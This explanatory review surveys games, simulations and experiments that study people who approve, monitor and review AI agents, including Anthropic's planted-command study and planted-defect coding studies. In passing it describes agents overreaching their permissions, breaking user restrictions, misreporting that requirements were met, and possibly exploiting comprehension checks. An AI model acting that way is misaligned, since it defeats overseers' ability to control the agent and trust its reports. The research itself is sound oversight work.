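# Games and Simulated Exercises for Studying the People Who Oversee AI

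## What overseers of AI do and how games are used to study them

Overseers of AI are the people who watch, approve, correct or stop an AI system to limit the harm it can do. The European Union's AI Act requires them for high-risk systems, and they matter more as AI agents spread. These agents carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider oversight effective if it makes harms from the system less likely and less severe. Whether overseers achieve that depends largely on how they behave, which researchers have studied by putting people into games, exercises and simulated work and recording what they do.

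### One prompt, four jobs

When a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug, the agent might edit a file and then pause for permission to test the repair. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the permission box shows the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can approve the command; approve it and not be asked again about that kind of command; approve it and switch to auto mode, in which an automated check reviews later actions; or refuse. A bare "no" ends the agent's turn, but if the developer types a reason with it, the agent receives the reason and continues working.

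This is an approval prompt, and answering one is what most people picture when they hear "human in the loop." The overseer judges one action before it happens, usually with little information. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project lists under that name, so the overseer cannot tell from the prompt alone what the command will do. Choosing "don't ask again" also saves a rule that allows the same command in later sessions.

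A developer can also monitor the agent as it runs. This is a different task because no prompt appears when a decision is due. The overseer has to spot a worrying sign in a stream of plans, commands and results while there is still time to act.

Reviewing finished work removes the time pressure, but an answer can look right even when the method was wrong. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then across the group. Instead, it used only one fly, whose speed happened to be close to the average. The answer fell within the laboratory's tolerance and counted as correct until the team looked at how the agent had produced it. Checking an agent's method can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a run in which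 five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a single question about the birthplaces of presidents.

The remaining job is to decide when to stop the system or refer the case upward. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists both responses and includes developers among the people an overseer might call in. This job depends as much on the overseer's authority as on their ability to notice problems. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist can overrule the AI on one scan, but the clinical lead decides whether to suspend the tool for a whole class of patients. A radiologist who notices a pattern of errors but tells nobody has failed as an overseer, despite monitoring well.

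One person may do all four jobs in an afternoon, but a test of one job is weak evidence about the others. The balance among the jobs is also shifting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats approval of every action as impossible once agents execute long chains of actions, and recommends human decisions at chosen points, along with monitoring and batch review. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, new interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default, but developers can choose Manual mode, which asks before most consequential actions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt the agent more often.

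Some oversight also happens before the agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits in advance and worked out plans with the agent, as well as monitoring and reviewing its work. Few experiments have studied this preventive work. Dhanorkar and colleagues complain that controlled studies of oversight consist largely of artificial verification tasks, in which people look for mistakes in AI output.

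### Why researchers use artificial settings

The complaint is fair, but real work is also hard to study because serious failures are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and that a developer answers 100 prompts a day. A researcher would need to watch about 10,000 working days to see 100 decisions about dangerous prompts. Political scientists have the same problem with wars, and *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends games for studying rare events and topics where evidence is hard to observe.

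In real work, usually nobody knows whether an overseer's decision was right. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this to mean that many people approve by reflex, which may well be true. But most prompts are probably harmless, and even a perfectly attentive overseer would approve nearly all of those. Without knowing which commands were bad, nobody can tell how many approvals came from good judgment and how many from inattention. Researchers can solve this by planting a dangerous action, because they then know how the overseer should respond to it.

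Researchers also cannot cause real harm, such as by letting an agent leak a stranger's passwords to see whether the overseer notices. But they cannot be sure that people behave in an artificial setting as they would at work, so such a setting is a poor choice where good records of real behavior exist. Tecott (2022) gives this advice about wargames in *Article Review 157*, and it applies equally well to the other instruments.

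### What the researcher controls and records

In a decision game, the researcher controls almost everything. Players see a series of prepared cases, each with an answer fixed in advance, and choose from a few responses. The researcher records their choices and sometimes how long each one took. For example, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure.

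In a controlled simulation, the researcher still sets the events, but participants also have work to finish, which competes with oversight for their attention. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what it presented as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what, whereas in a quiz about dangerous commands they would have known what to look for. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command.

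Researchers who run wargames give up some of this control so that players can face the results of their own choices. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues define a wargame as having human players, immersion in a scenario, rules, and outcomes that depend on what the players do. The definition doesn't require a war, and they suggest natural disasters and business as possible subjects. The researcher sets the opening situation and the rules, then records the moves and often the arguments that led to them. After the first move, two groups may face different problems, which makes their later decisions hard to compare. The outcome also depends heavily on the adjudicators, who decide the effects of each move. Tecott warns that they sometimes push a game in the direction they want.

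Tabletop exercises are even less structured. Participants take roles and talk through their response to an unfolding crisis, while a facilitator controls the story and decides when to release new facts. The record is mainly what people said they would do, whom they wanted to call, and where they disagreed about who had authority. Usually no rules determine the consequences of a stated decision, so an exercise is better at revealing a gap in a plan than at measuring how often people would run into it. Organizers use these labels loosely, and some events they call wargames are tabletop exercises by this description.

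### Games with no people in them

This literature also uses "game" in the game-theory sense, to mean a mathematical description of players, their options and their payoffs. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) presents one example. At each step, a fixed, already trained agent proposes an action. An AI player chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and at the same moment a human player chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The action proceeds unless the AI asks and the human oversees, in which case a correction or a shutdown can replace it.

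Overman and Bayati prove that, in this arrangement, if switching from "ask" to "play" at some point does not make the AI player worse off, it does not make the human worse off either. The proof assumes that any change in a player's own strategy changes that player's payoff and one shared quantity by exactly the same amount, and that the human gains nothing merely from being asked. They also simulated a small grid world with patches of lava, where both players lost 50 points for an unsafe step and 0.1 for each act of asking or overseeing. Two learning programs cut unsafe outcomes there from about 15% to zero. In 144 simulated scenarios about using software tools, language models played both roles, including the "human". Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work.

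Such a model can show which incentives would lead players who learn from their payoffs to oversee sensibly, but not how people actually oversee, because it assumes much of what an experiment would measure. It assumes that the human in the grid world can recognize danger. In the tool scenarios, the step is always safe when the AI asks and the human oversees, so a human player who checks never misses a danger. According to the lay summary of *The Oversight Game*, the work was motivated by the worry that people will stop giving useful responses if an AI asks them too often. The model represents that burden as a fixed penalty per question, and the hundredth correction is as good as the first. Only data from people can show whether real corrections stay that good.

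### Two meanings of escalation

Researchers on war and researchers on software both count "escalations" but mean different things by the word. Tecott writes of the risk that conventional fighting could escalate to nuclear use, meaning that it could move to a more dangerous level of confrontation. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a coordinating program decides whether to escalate an agent's request to a human, which means passing the decision to someone with more authority. It is clearer to call the first "conflict escalation" and the second "referral".

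"Escalation" can mean referring a decision to a superior or intensifying a conflict. An officer in a wargame who refers an AI system's recommendation to strike to a superior before acting may prevent the conflict from intensifying. If a study reports only an "escalation rate", readers cannot tell whether a high number is good news.

### Hits, false alarms and the two numbers behind them

When an overseer must approve or block each action, blocking a bad action is a hit, approving a bad action is a miss, and blocking a harmless action is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of bad actions blocked, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless actions blocked. Both rates are needed to judge an overseer, because one who blocks every action is useless despite having a perfect hit rate.

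Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates two reasons why an overseer might miss something: the bad actions may look like harmless ones, or the overseer may want a great deal of evidence before blocking. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, brought the theory to the oversight of AI. In its standard form, every action gives the overseer some impression of danger. Impressions of harmless actions spread out in a bell curve around a low average, and impressions of bad actions form a curve of the same width around a higher one. The overseer blocks whenever the impression passes a threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, is a standard guide to the formulas:

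d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas can be derived by measuring positions in standard deviations, with the average harmless action at 0, the average bad action at d′ and the threshold at k. The share of harmless actions above the threshold, F, then gives z(F) = −k, and the share of bad actions above it, H, gives z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′, the distance between the curves, which is the overseer's sensitivity. Adding them and multiplying by −½ gives the response criterion, c = k − d′/2, which is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the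 curves. A higher c means fewer blocks.

Suppose two overseers, Ana and Ben, each judge 100 bad and 100 harmless actions. Ana blocks 84 of the bad actions and 16 of the harmless ones, so her d′ is about 2.0 and her c is 0. Ben blocks 50 of the bad actions and 2 of the harmless ones, so his d′ is about 2.1 and his c is about 1.0. Ben misses about three times as many bad actions as Ana, and 74% of his decisions are right compared with 84% of hers, yet he can tell bad from harmless at least as well as she can. Training him to spot dangerous commands would not address his high threshold for blocking, which may be reasonable where bad actions are rare and interruptions are very disruptive. A hit rate alone, such as the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, cannot distinguish people who fail to see danger from people who are reluctant to block.

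If an overseer blocks all of 20 bad actions, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* gives a conventional fix, which is to cap the rate at (N − 1)/N for N trials, or 19/20 here, with a z of about 1.6. With 100 trials the cap would be 99/100 and z about 2.3, so the same perfect performance gets a higher score in a longer test. If a study plants only one error per person, each participant's hit rate can only be 0 or 1, so any useful d′ has to describe the group. The scheme also has no category for referrals. If a researcher counts them as blocks, an overseer who refers every case looks the same as one who blocks every case, although the two would have quite different effects at work.

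### Three kinds of validity

Even a correctly calculated score may lack construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what it is said to measure. For example, a player who has memorized dangerous commands may do very well in a decision game but never read the prompts at work. In that case, the game has measured the player's knowledge, even though its designer reports the score as a measure of vigilance.

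Ecological validity is how closely a study resembles the real setting in the conditions and behavior that matter. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues claim it is the main advantage of wargames over surveys, because players are immersed, interact with one another and face the consequences of their choices. They also acknowledge that richer games make it harder to isolate what caused a decision. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who introduced the term, used it differently, to mean how reliably a cue in the environment indicates what a person is trying to judge. In his sense, an unfamiliar web address in a command has high ecological validity if such addresses usually indicate theft.

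A finding has external validity if it holds for other people, tasks and settings. Realism does not guarantee this. Tecott points out that a wargame may be more realistic than a survey but still not realistic enough to support claims about leaders who face the deaths of millions, and that behavior in one fictional scenario leading to war may not carry over to another. Oversight studies run the same risk on a smaller scale. Findings from a simulation that exactly reproduces a developer's screen might still not apply to radiologists.

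## Games in which players approve or block an agent's commands

The simplest way to study approval is to give people a series of prompts without the surrounding work. One example is a browser game that first appeared in 2026 with scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, a developer's blog post about the risks of coding agents. The player acts as a coding agent's human supervisor and has 60 seconds to get through as many of its commands as possible. Each prompt shows one command below a log of what the agent has been doing, which resembles terminal output. The player approves or denies the command, and the next one appears.

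Players gain points for correct decisions and lose points for approving a threat or blocking a harmless command. An error also freezes the game for a couple of seconds, so the player loses time. The median score is 350, and anything above 2,800 is in the top 5%. Players finished below zero in 32.9% of rounds. Neither of the developer's two posts about the game gives the points for each outcome. This matters because how suspicious a player should be depends on the relative size of the penalties. If the penalty for approving a threat were ten times the penalty for blocking a harmless command, a good player would block quite a few harmless commands.

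### What the players missed

scalex.dev later analyzed over 40,000 rounds, containing about 409,000 decisions. That is roughly ten decisions per round, or one every six seconds. About 34% of the commands were threats, so a typical player met three or four of them, and the average player missed one threat in three.

Players caught some kinds of threat much more often than others. They missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as those that would erase a disk. They missed 23.8% of commands that would make a lasting change to the computer's settings, 33.4% of those that would send data out or run untrusted code, and 35.0% of those that would reach beyond the project, for example to read stored passwords. One plausible reason is that players relied more on recognizing notorious commands than on working out what a command would do. Most programmers have heard of the command that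 deletes everything, but a command that reads a password file looks much like one that reads any other file.

For three of the game's 37 threats, the command looked routine and the evidence against it was in the log. Players missed these 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other threats of the same general kind, and nearly two-thirds approved the worst of the three. The developer suspects that players were not reading the log closely. That may be right, but at six seconds per decision, some may have read it without understanding it in time. The two explanations would call for different remedies, but researchers cannot tell them apart from approve-or-deny clicks alone.

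Players also blocked many harmless commands. They refused commands to switch to a company's internal source of software packages 59% of the time, to clear out old build files 45% of the time, and to stop whatever program was using a particular network port 43% of the time. In real work, each refusal would have needlessly delayed the agent.

The right answer to one command depended on the contents of the player's shell profile, a file of personal settings for the command line that neither the game nor the agent could see. The command would have displayed the file, and 45.9% of players approved it. The game treats the file as sensitive because many developers keep passwords for online services in it. Others objected, in a discussion on the forum Hacker News, that they keep nothing secret there. For those players, approving the command was reasonable, but the game counted it as a miss.

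### Why catching every threat is not enough

In the game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% of all players did so while blocking at most one in five harmless commands. About four in ten of the players who caught every threat therefore had a higher false-alarm rate than that. Some of them blocked every command, which earns the title "Human Bottleneck" in the game. Another 7% of players approved every command.

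Even the 20.8% probably reflects a good deal of luck, because a round contains so few threats. A player with a two-thirds chance of catching each threat will catch three out of three about 30% of the time, so a perfect minute is weak evidence that a player is an unusually good overseer.

The published figures allow only a guess at d′ for the players as a group, because the developer gives a "mean accuracy" of 66.3% without saying whether it covers all decisions or only threats. If it covers all decisions, players must have blocked about a third of the harmless commands as well as two-thirds of the threats, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. They would also have been right no more often than someone who approved every command, since about 66% of the commands were harmless.

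The developer also looked for fatigue. When players were grouped by how many commands they completed, every group's miss rate fell over the first couple of commands and rose again toward the end. The original post says that fatigue "measurably set in" within the minute, but the later analysis notes that players may have been rushing to fit in a few more commands before time ran out. A 60-second game is also poorly suited to studying fatigue over a long day.

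The players chose to take part and had nothing to lose except a score. A few cheated, including one who claimed to have reviewed 465 commands in a minute. The earliest rounds are missing because the developer added the statistics only after launch. The developer was also arguing for a position, since both posts call approval prompts a weak safeguard and recommend sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. These limitations don't make the numbers wrong, and the developer says that the game is "not an academic study". The game is most useful for comparing one kind of threat with another, since all of the players worked under the same artificial conditions.

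### One dangerous prompt in a coding session

Unlike players of the game, the testers in Anthropic's August 2026 study did not know that threats were coming, and only 143 of the 1,053 (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command planted in their session. A research vendor recruited the testers and recorded their answers, and they worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at risk. The sampling error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points either way. The testers' miss rate of 86.4% is far above the game's one in three, probably in large part because the danger was rare and they were not looking for it.

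The testers were blinded in the sense that they did not know which of their behaviors the study was measuring, and they may well have assumed it was measuring the quality of their code. This is a strength of the design. But they still knew they were in a study, and some may have reasoned that a command in a test environment could not hurt anybody.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people get worse as a session goes on, as one would expect of someone who has clicked "yes" 50 times without incident. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. The comparison is fair if the timing of the command was random, but Anthropic's article does not say how the study set it. Testers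 who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the beginning.

### What one planted command cannot show

Planting only one command per tester keeps dangerous commands rare, and a second might have alerted testers to the study. But the result then shows almost nothing about any individual. A catch rate of 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven is careful and would catch nearly every dangerous command while the rest would catch almost none, or that everyone has roughly the same small chance of noticing. In the first case, a company could improve oversight by finding the careful people and giving them the job. In the second, it would have to change the prompts or the work. Researchers would need to plant several commands per person to tell which is true.

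The testers' false-alarm rate is also missing, and without it nobody can calculate their sensitivity (d′). If they blocked 1% of the harmless prompts, their d′ would be about 1.2, meaning they had some ability to recognize danger but required strong evidence before blocking. If they blocked 13.6%, their d′ would be zero, meaning they did no better than blocking at random. The sessions included many ordinary prompts, so the vendor may have the data to calculate the false-alarm rate.

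The same gap affects the comparison that most interested Anthropic, between the testers and auto mode, its own automated check. Given the 1,053 dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 937 (89%). It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that it had allowed, so both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have caught 943, barely more than auto mode alone. These figures cover only dangerous commands, and the article does not report how many of the testers' harmless commands auto mode would have stopped.

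Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, because the study compared its customers' judgment with its own product. It published the study in the announcement that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans, which also promotes auto mode for longer unattended sessions and higher output. Still, the main result is a count of clicks that an outside vendor recorded, which leaves little room for wishful interpretation, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for small flaws in the method to explain. Simon Willison, a programmer who covered the announcement on his weblog, accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval. He wanted more independent confirmation of the announcement's separate claim about attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

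Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The study provides little evidence about that kind of review, in which the overseer knows beforehand that the next action matters.

### Checking whether the overseer understands

A click on "approve" does not show whether the overseer knew what the command would do. In *Stop Pressing 1*, presented at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, cybersecurity educator Rita Sabri describes a pilot in high school computer science classes that tries to measure that knowledge directly.

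The pilot compares three kinds of approval. In the first, students see an ordinary confirmation prompt. In the second, they must type a plain-language prediction of what the agent is about to do before they can approve it. In the third, the agent writes the questions that check the student's understanding. Sabri includes this version partly to find out whether a compromised agent could exploit the check, which is a sensible worry because the agent can choose what its questions leave out. The planted errors include actions that differ from the agent's description, side effects it did not mention, and misleading summaries.

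Sabri scores students by comparing their predictions with what the agent did, ignoring the agent's own account. She also counts how often they catch the planted errors and how often they flag clean requests, which gives the false-alarm rate missing from Anthropic's study. The typed predictions should also help with the puzzle of the unread log, because a student who predicts the harmful effect and approves the command anyway has a different problem from one who did not foresee it. However, someone has to judge whether a teenager's sentence matches what a command did, and they can get it wrong.

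The published abstracts give no results, so it is not yet known whether the checks work. In the description of a related talk, Sabri says that the idea comes from classroom assessment and that the prototype draws on experience with 100 students. She is testing her own invention, although she promises to show where it adds friction without any benefit. A comprehension check is also hard to hide. Students who have to predict every action can see that somebody cares whether they are reading, and they may read more carefully for that reason alone.

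### Changing what the prompt shows

Overseers can also fail because the prompt leaves out what they need to know. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look acceptable on their own but break a restriction the user set at the start. For example, a user may allow an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent may later ask to send that auditor a file containing the full records. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the overseer has to know what is in the file to spot the violation.

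Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each saw one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six harmless and six that broke the rules. The simplest prompt had a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third added the user's original restriction and a full chronological log of events. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined the relevant ones into a single statement of what the action would cause. The last two columns of the table give d′ and c, calculated from the combined decisions of each group of 20.

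| Prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.8 | 0.2 |

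Volunteers with the richer prompts were better at telling forbidden actions from harmless ones, and they were also more willing to block actions overall. Both changes reduced the number of forbidden actions that got through, but the greater willingness to block also led volunteers to refuse more harmless actions. The first column alone doesn't show that part of the improvement came from this willingness rather than from better judgment.

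Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Hossain and colleagues propose arranging those facts around the consequence, but the benefit of doing so is less certain. After adjustment, the fourth group's approval rate for forbidden actions was 7.9 percentage points lower than the third's, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For violations that depended on several linked steps, the two groups did equally badly, each approving 7 of 30.

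The simplest prompt did not display the restriction that the action would break, so its 55% miss rate should not be attributed to carelessness. Hossain's volunteers could not have learned what was in the file by paying more attention. More attention would have helped Anthropic's testers, who approved commands whose danger was visible on the screen.

In a smaller experiment, *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 16 participants complete three tasks with each of two approval interfaces, and varied which interface came first. Having everyone use both interfaces removes the risk that one is tested by more cautious people. But the agent exceeded its limits in four of the six tasks, so each person had only two chances to raise a false alarm.

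### Setting the rules in advance

If people answer permission prompts badly, it might help to let them set permissions beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the day's 18 actions, 11 were required by the user's requests and seven were overreach, which means nobody had asked for them. Examples of overreach included reading private messages and buying a lounge pass.

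One group approved or denied all 18 actions. They approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the overreach. For a second group, an AI model automatically allowed eight actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. The filtering did not seem to make people more suspicious, even though most of the actions they reviewed should have been refused. They approved 46.1% of the overreach.

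The third group wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them as prompts. They then approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who had judged every action. Yan cannot say why, because the study did not ask for their reasons, but people who had written rules may have felt that they had already been careful. Yan also recruited extra participants for this group alone after the random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

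Yan registered the main analyses in advance and funded the study independently. The rules were the new design being tested, and they did worse than ordinary prompts, so there is little reason to suspect that bias toward the new design shaped the result. The definition of a miss is more debatable. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which counted as overreach because the user had not requested it, though many travelers would be glad of the call. Only 35% approved reading private messages. All three groups, including the one that approved the most overreach, reported high control over the assistant.

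## Simulated work in which the agent's mistakes are planted

Yan's participants could reasonably disagree that a call to the airport was overreach. Researchers can avoid such disputes by choosing a task with a checkable answer, such as whether a program that totals a member's bill subtracts refunds.

The researchers then plant an error, such as code that ignores refunds, and give participants realistic tools: the written requirements, an editor, a way to run the code and an agent to question. They record what each participant does and, separately, whether the error is still there at the end. They need both records because someone can run a dozen tests without running the one that would reveal the error. The work is also harder than answering an approval prompt. Anthropic's 1,053 testers could have stopped a visibly dangerous command with one click, whereas these participants have to find,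 understand and repair the error.

### Six tasks with a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the study's automatic checks. In the remaining two, an obvious error made the checks fail, and a comment pointed it out. Participants could not hand in their work until the checks passed, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Each of the two rounds had one task of each kind, and participants saw their first-round results before starting the second.

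The billing task shows how a defect can go unnoticed despite a fair amount of checking. The program was supposed to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancellations, but the agent's code ignored refunds too. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

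Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The rate varied widely by task. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling program that merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers wrote.

In six of the 43 failures, the participant relied on the required checks alone. In 23, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five, the participant tested for a plausible problem that was not the real one. In another five, the participant produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognize what it meant, and in the last four, the participant recognized the defect but could not fix it. Telling these people to check more would probably have achieved little, because most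 of them were already checking and needed a better idea of what could be wrong.

Participants improved, resolving 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to do any extra checking, but their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better. They may have improved partly because the first-round results had revealed the design of the study. One participant who had failed a task concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Someone who expects a trap is no longer behaving like an ordinary user, so the first-round figure is probably the better guide to unprompted checking.

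### Does a visible failure keep people alert?

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom described failures that had jolted them into paying attention. One had caught an AI citing an article that did not exist. The experiment let the researchers see how long such alertness lasts. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, and one of the 11 that came after a visible failure followed by one correct task.

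If this is right, a single success is enough to make people relax again, so occasional failures probably won't keep overseers careful. But the comparison is very fragile. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and if they had resolved one more defect, the difference between the groups would no longer have been significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The two groups also faced different mixes of tasks. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for each task's difficulty, but they had to estimate that difficulty from about a dozen attempts per task.

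The broader comparison showed no effect. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in their round and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison is also confounded, because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first. Dissanayake and colleagues call their evidence for short-lived alertness suggestive, and it is best treated as a hypothesis to test in a larger experiment.

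### Perceived, behavioral and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people often confuse. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants think they evaluated the agent's work, measured by their self-rated confidence and thoroughness. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly did to check it, such as rereading the requirements, running tests and questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the planted defect.

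Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had resolved a defect. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.3 for resolved defects and 4.1 for unresolved ones. A company that asked its developers to flag work they felt unsure about would have missed most of these errors.

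A larger experiment had a similar result. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on AI-written assertions, some of which were wrong. An assertion is a line of code stating what must be true of a program's result. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. If rejecting an incorrect assertion counts as a hit, their hit rate was 49% and their false-alarm rate 26%, which gives a d′ of only about 0.6. They took an average of 97 seconds when they accepted an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds when they rejected one.

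Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen of Dissanayake's participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Comparisons between people were of little use, perhaps because people have different ideas of what "thorough" means.

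Keyboard and mouse activity could also mislead a manager trying to judge diligence. Participants typed less when they resolved a defect, spending 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. But pauses don't prove careful thought, since someone looking at their phone would produce the same log.

The participants also wore glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that measured heart rate and breathing. Across all silent-defect tasks, people who resolved the defect shifted their gaze less often. But among the 16 people with one success and one failure, their eyes settled on something more often during the success, the reverse of the overall pattern. The overall pattern probably reflected differences between people more than differences in how well they oversaw the agent. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish successes from failures, although averaging them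 over a whole task could have hidden brief changes.

The best indicator of whether participants resolved the defect was time. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking for the defect.

Effective oversight is the right thing to measure, but this measure of it is incomplete. The four people who saw a defect but could not fix it count the same as those who never looked, although at work those four could have asked a colleague for help. The score also covers only tasks with a defect, so it doesn't penalize needlessly rewriting correct code.

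### Reviewing and watching agents that use a computer

Some agents use a web browser on a person's behalf, so their mistakes are spread over many pages. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that shows a log of the agent's steps beside screenshots of the pages it visited. They used real runs of the agent rather than planting errors, and for the second and third studies they picked a mixture of right and wrong answers to questions whose correct answers were known.

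In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues planted dark patterns in websites instead of planting mistakes in the agent's work. Dark patterns are designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box that allows data sharing. Tang and colleagues built 16 websites modeled on popular ones, each with one dark pattern. Participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the other eight.

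| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, first study | 12 | Run three online errands at once with the agent | 16 of 31 completed attempts were wrong |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | 12, including 8 from the first | Judge finished answers with one of three kinds of summary | 39% to 65% of wrong answers judged correctly, depending on the summary |
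| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 new people | Judge finished answers with the existing interface and a new one | 72.9% of judgments right with the existing interface, 77.1% with the new one |
| Tang and colleagues | 22 | Do eight web tasks alone and watch an agent do eight | Dark patterns avoided 72% of the time alone and 85% when watching, averaged over the 16 patterns |

In the first Magentic-UI study, the hardest task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer.

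The second study suggested that people accept wrong answers because the agent's process seems reasonable. Participants often said that it did, and they judged wrong answers least accurately, at 39%, when the process was shown as a flowchart. They did best, at 65%, with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. But each format came with its own questions, only two of which had wrong answers, so the flowchart questions may simply have been harder.

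Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new interface for the third study, but accuracy barely rose, from 35 correct judgments out of 48 to 37. The averages in the paper imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so they caught no additional errors with the new one. The gain came entirely from the fact that they rejected two fewer correct answers. Participants did find errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. When they accepted a wrong answer, however, their confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. Green check marks may partly explain this, because the interface displayed one whenever the agent had reported meeting a requirement, even if it had not. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft and were testing their own design, which makes this unflattering result more believable.

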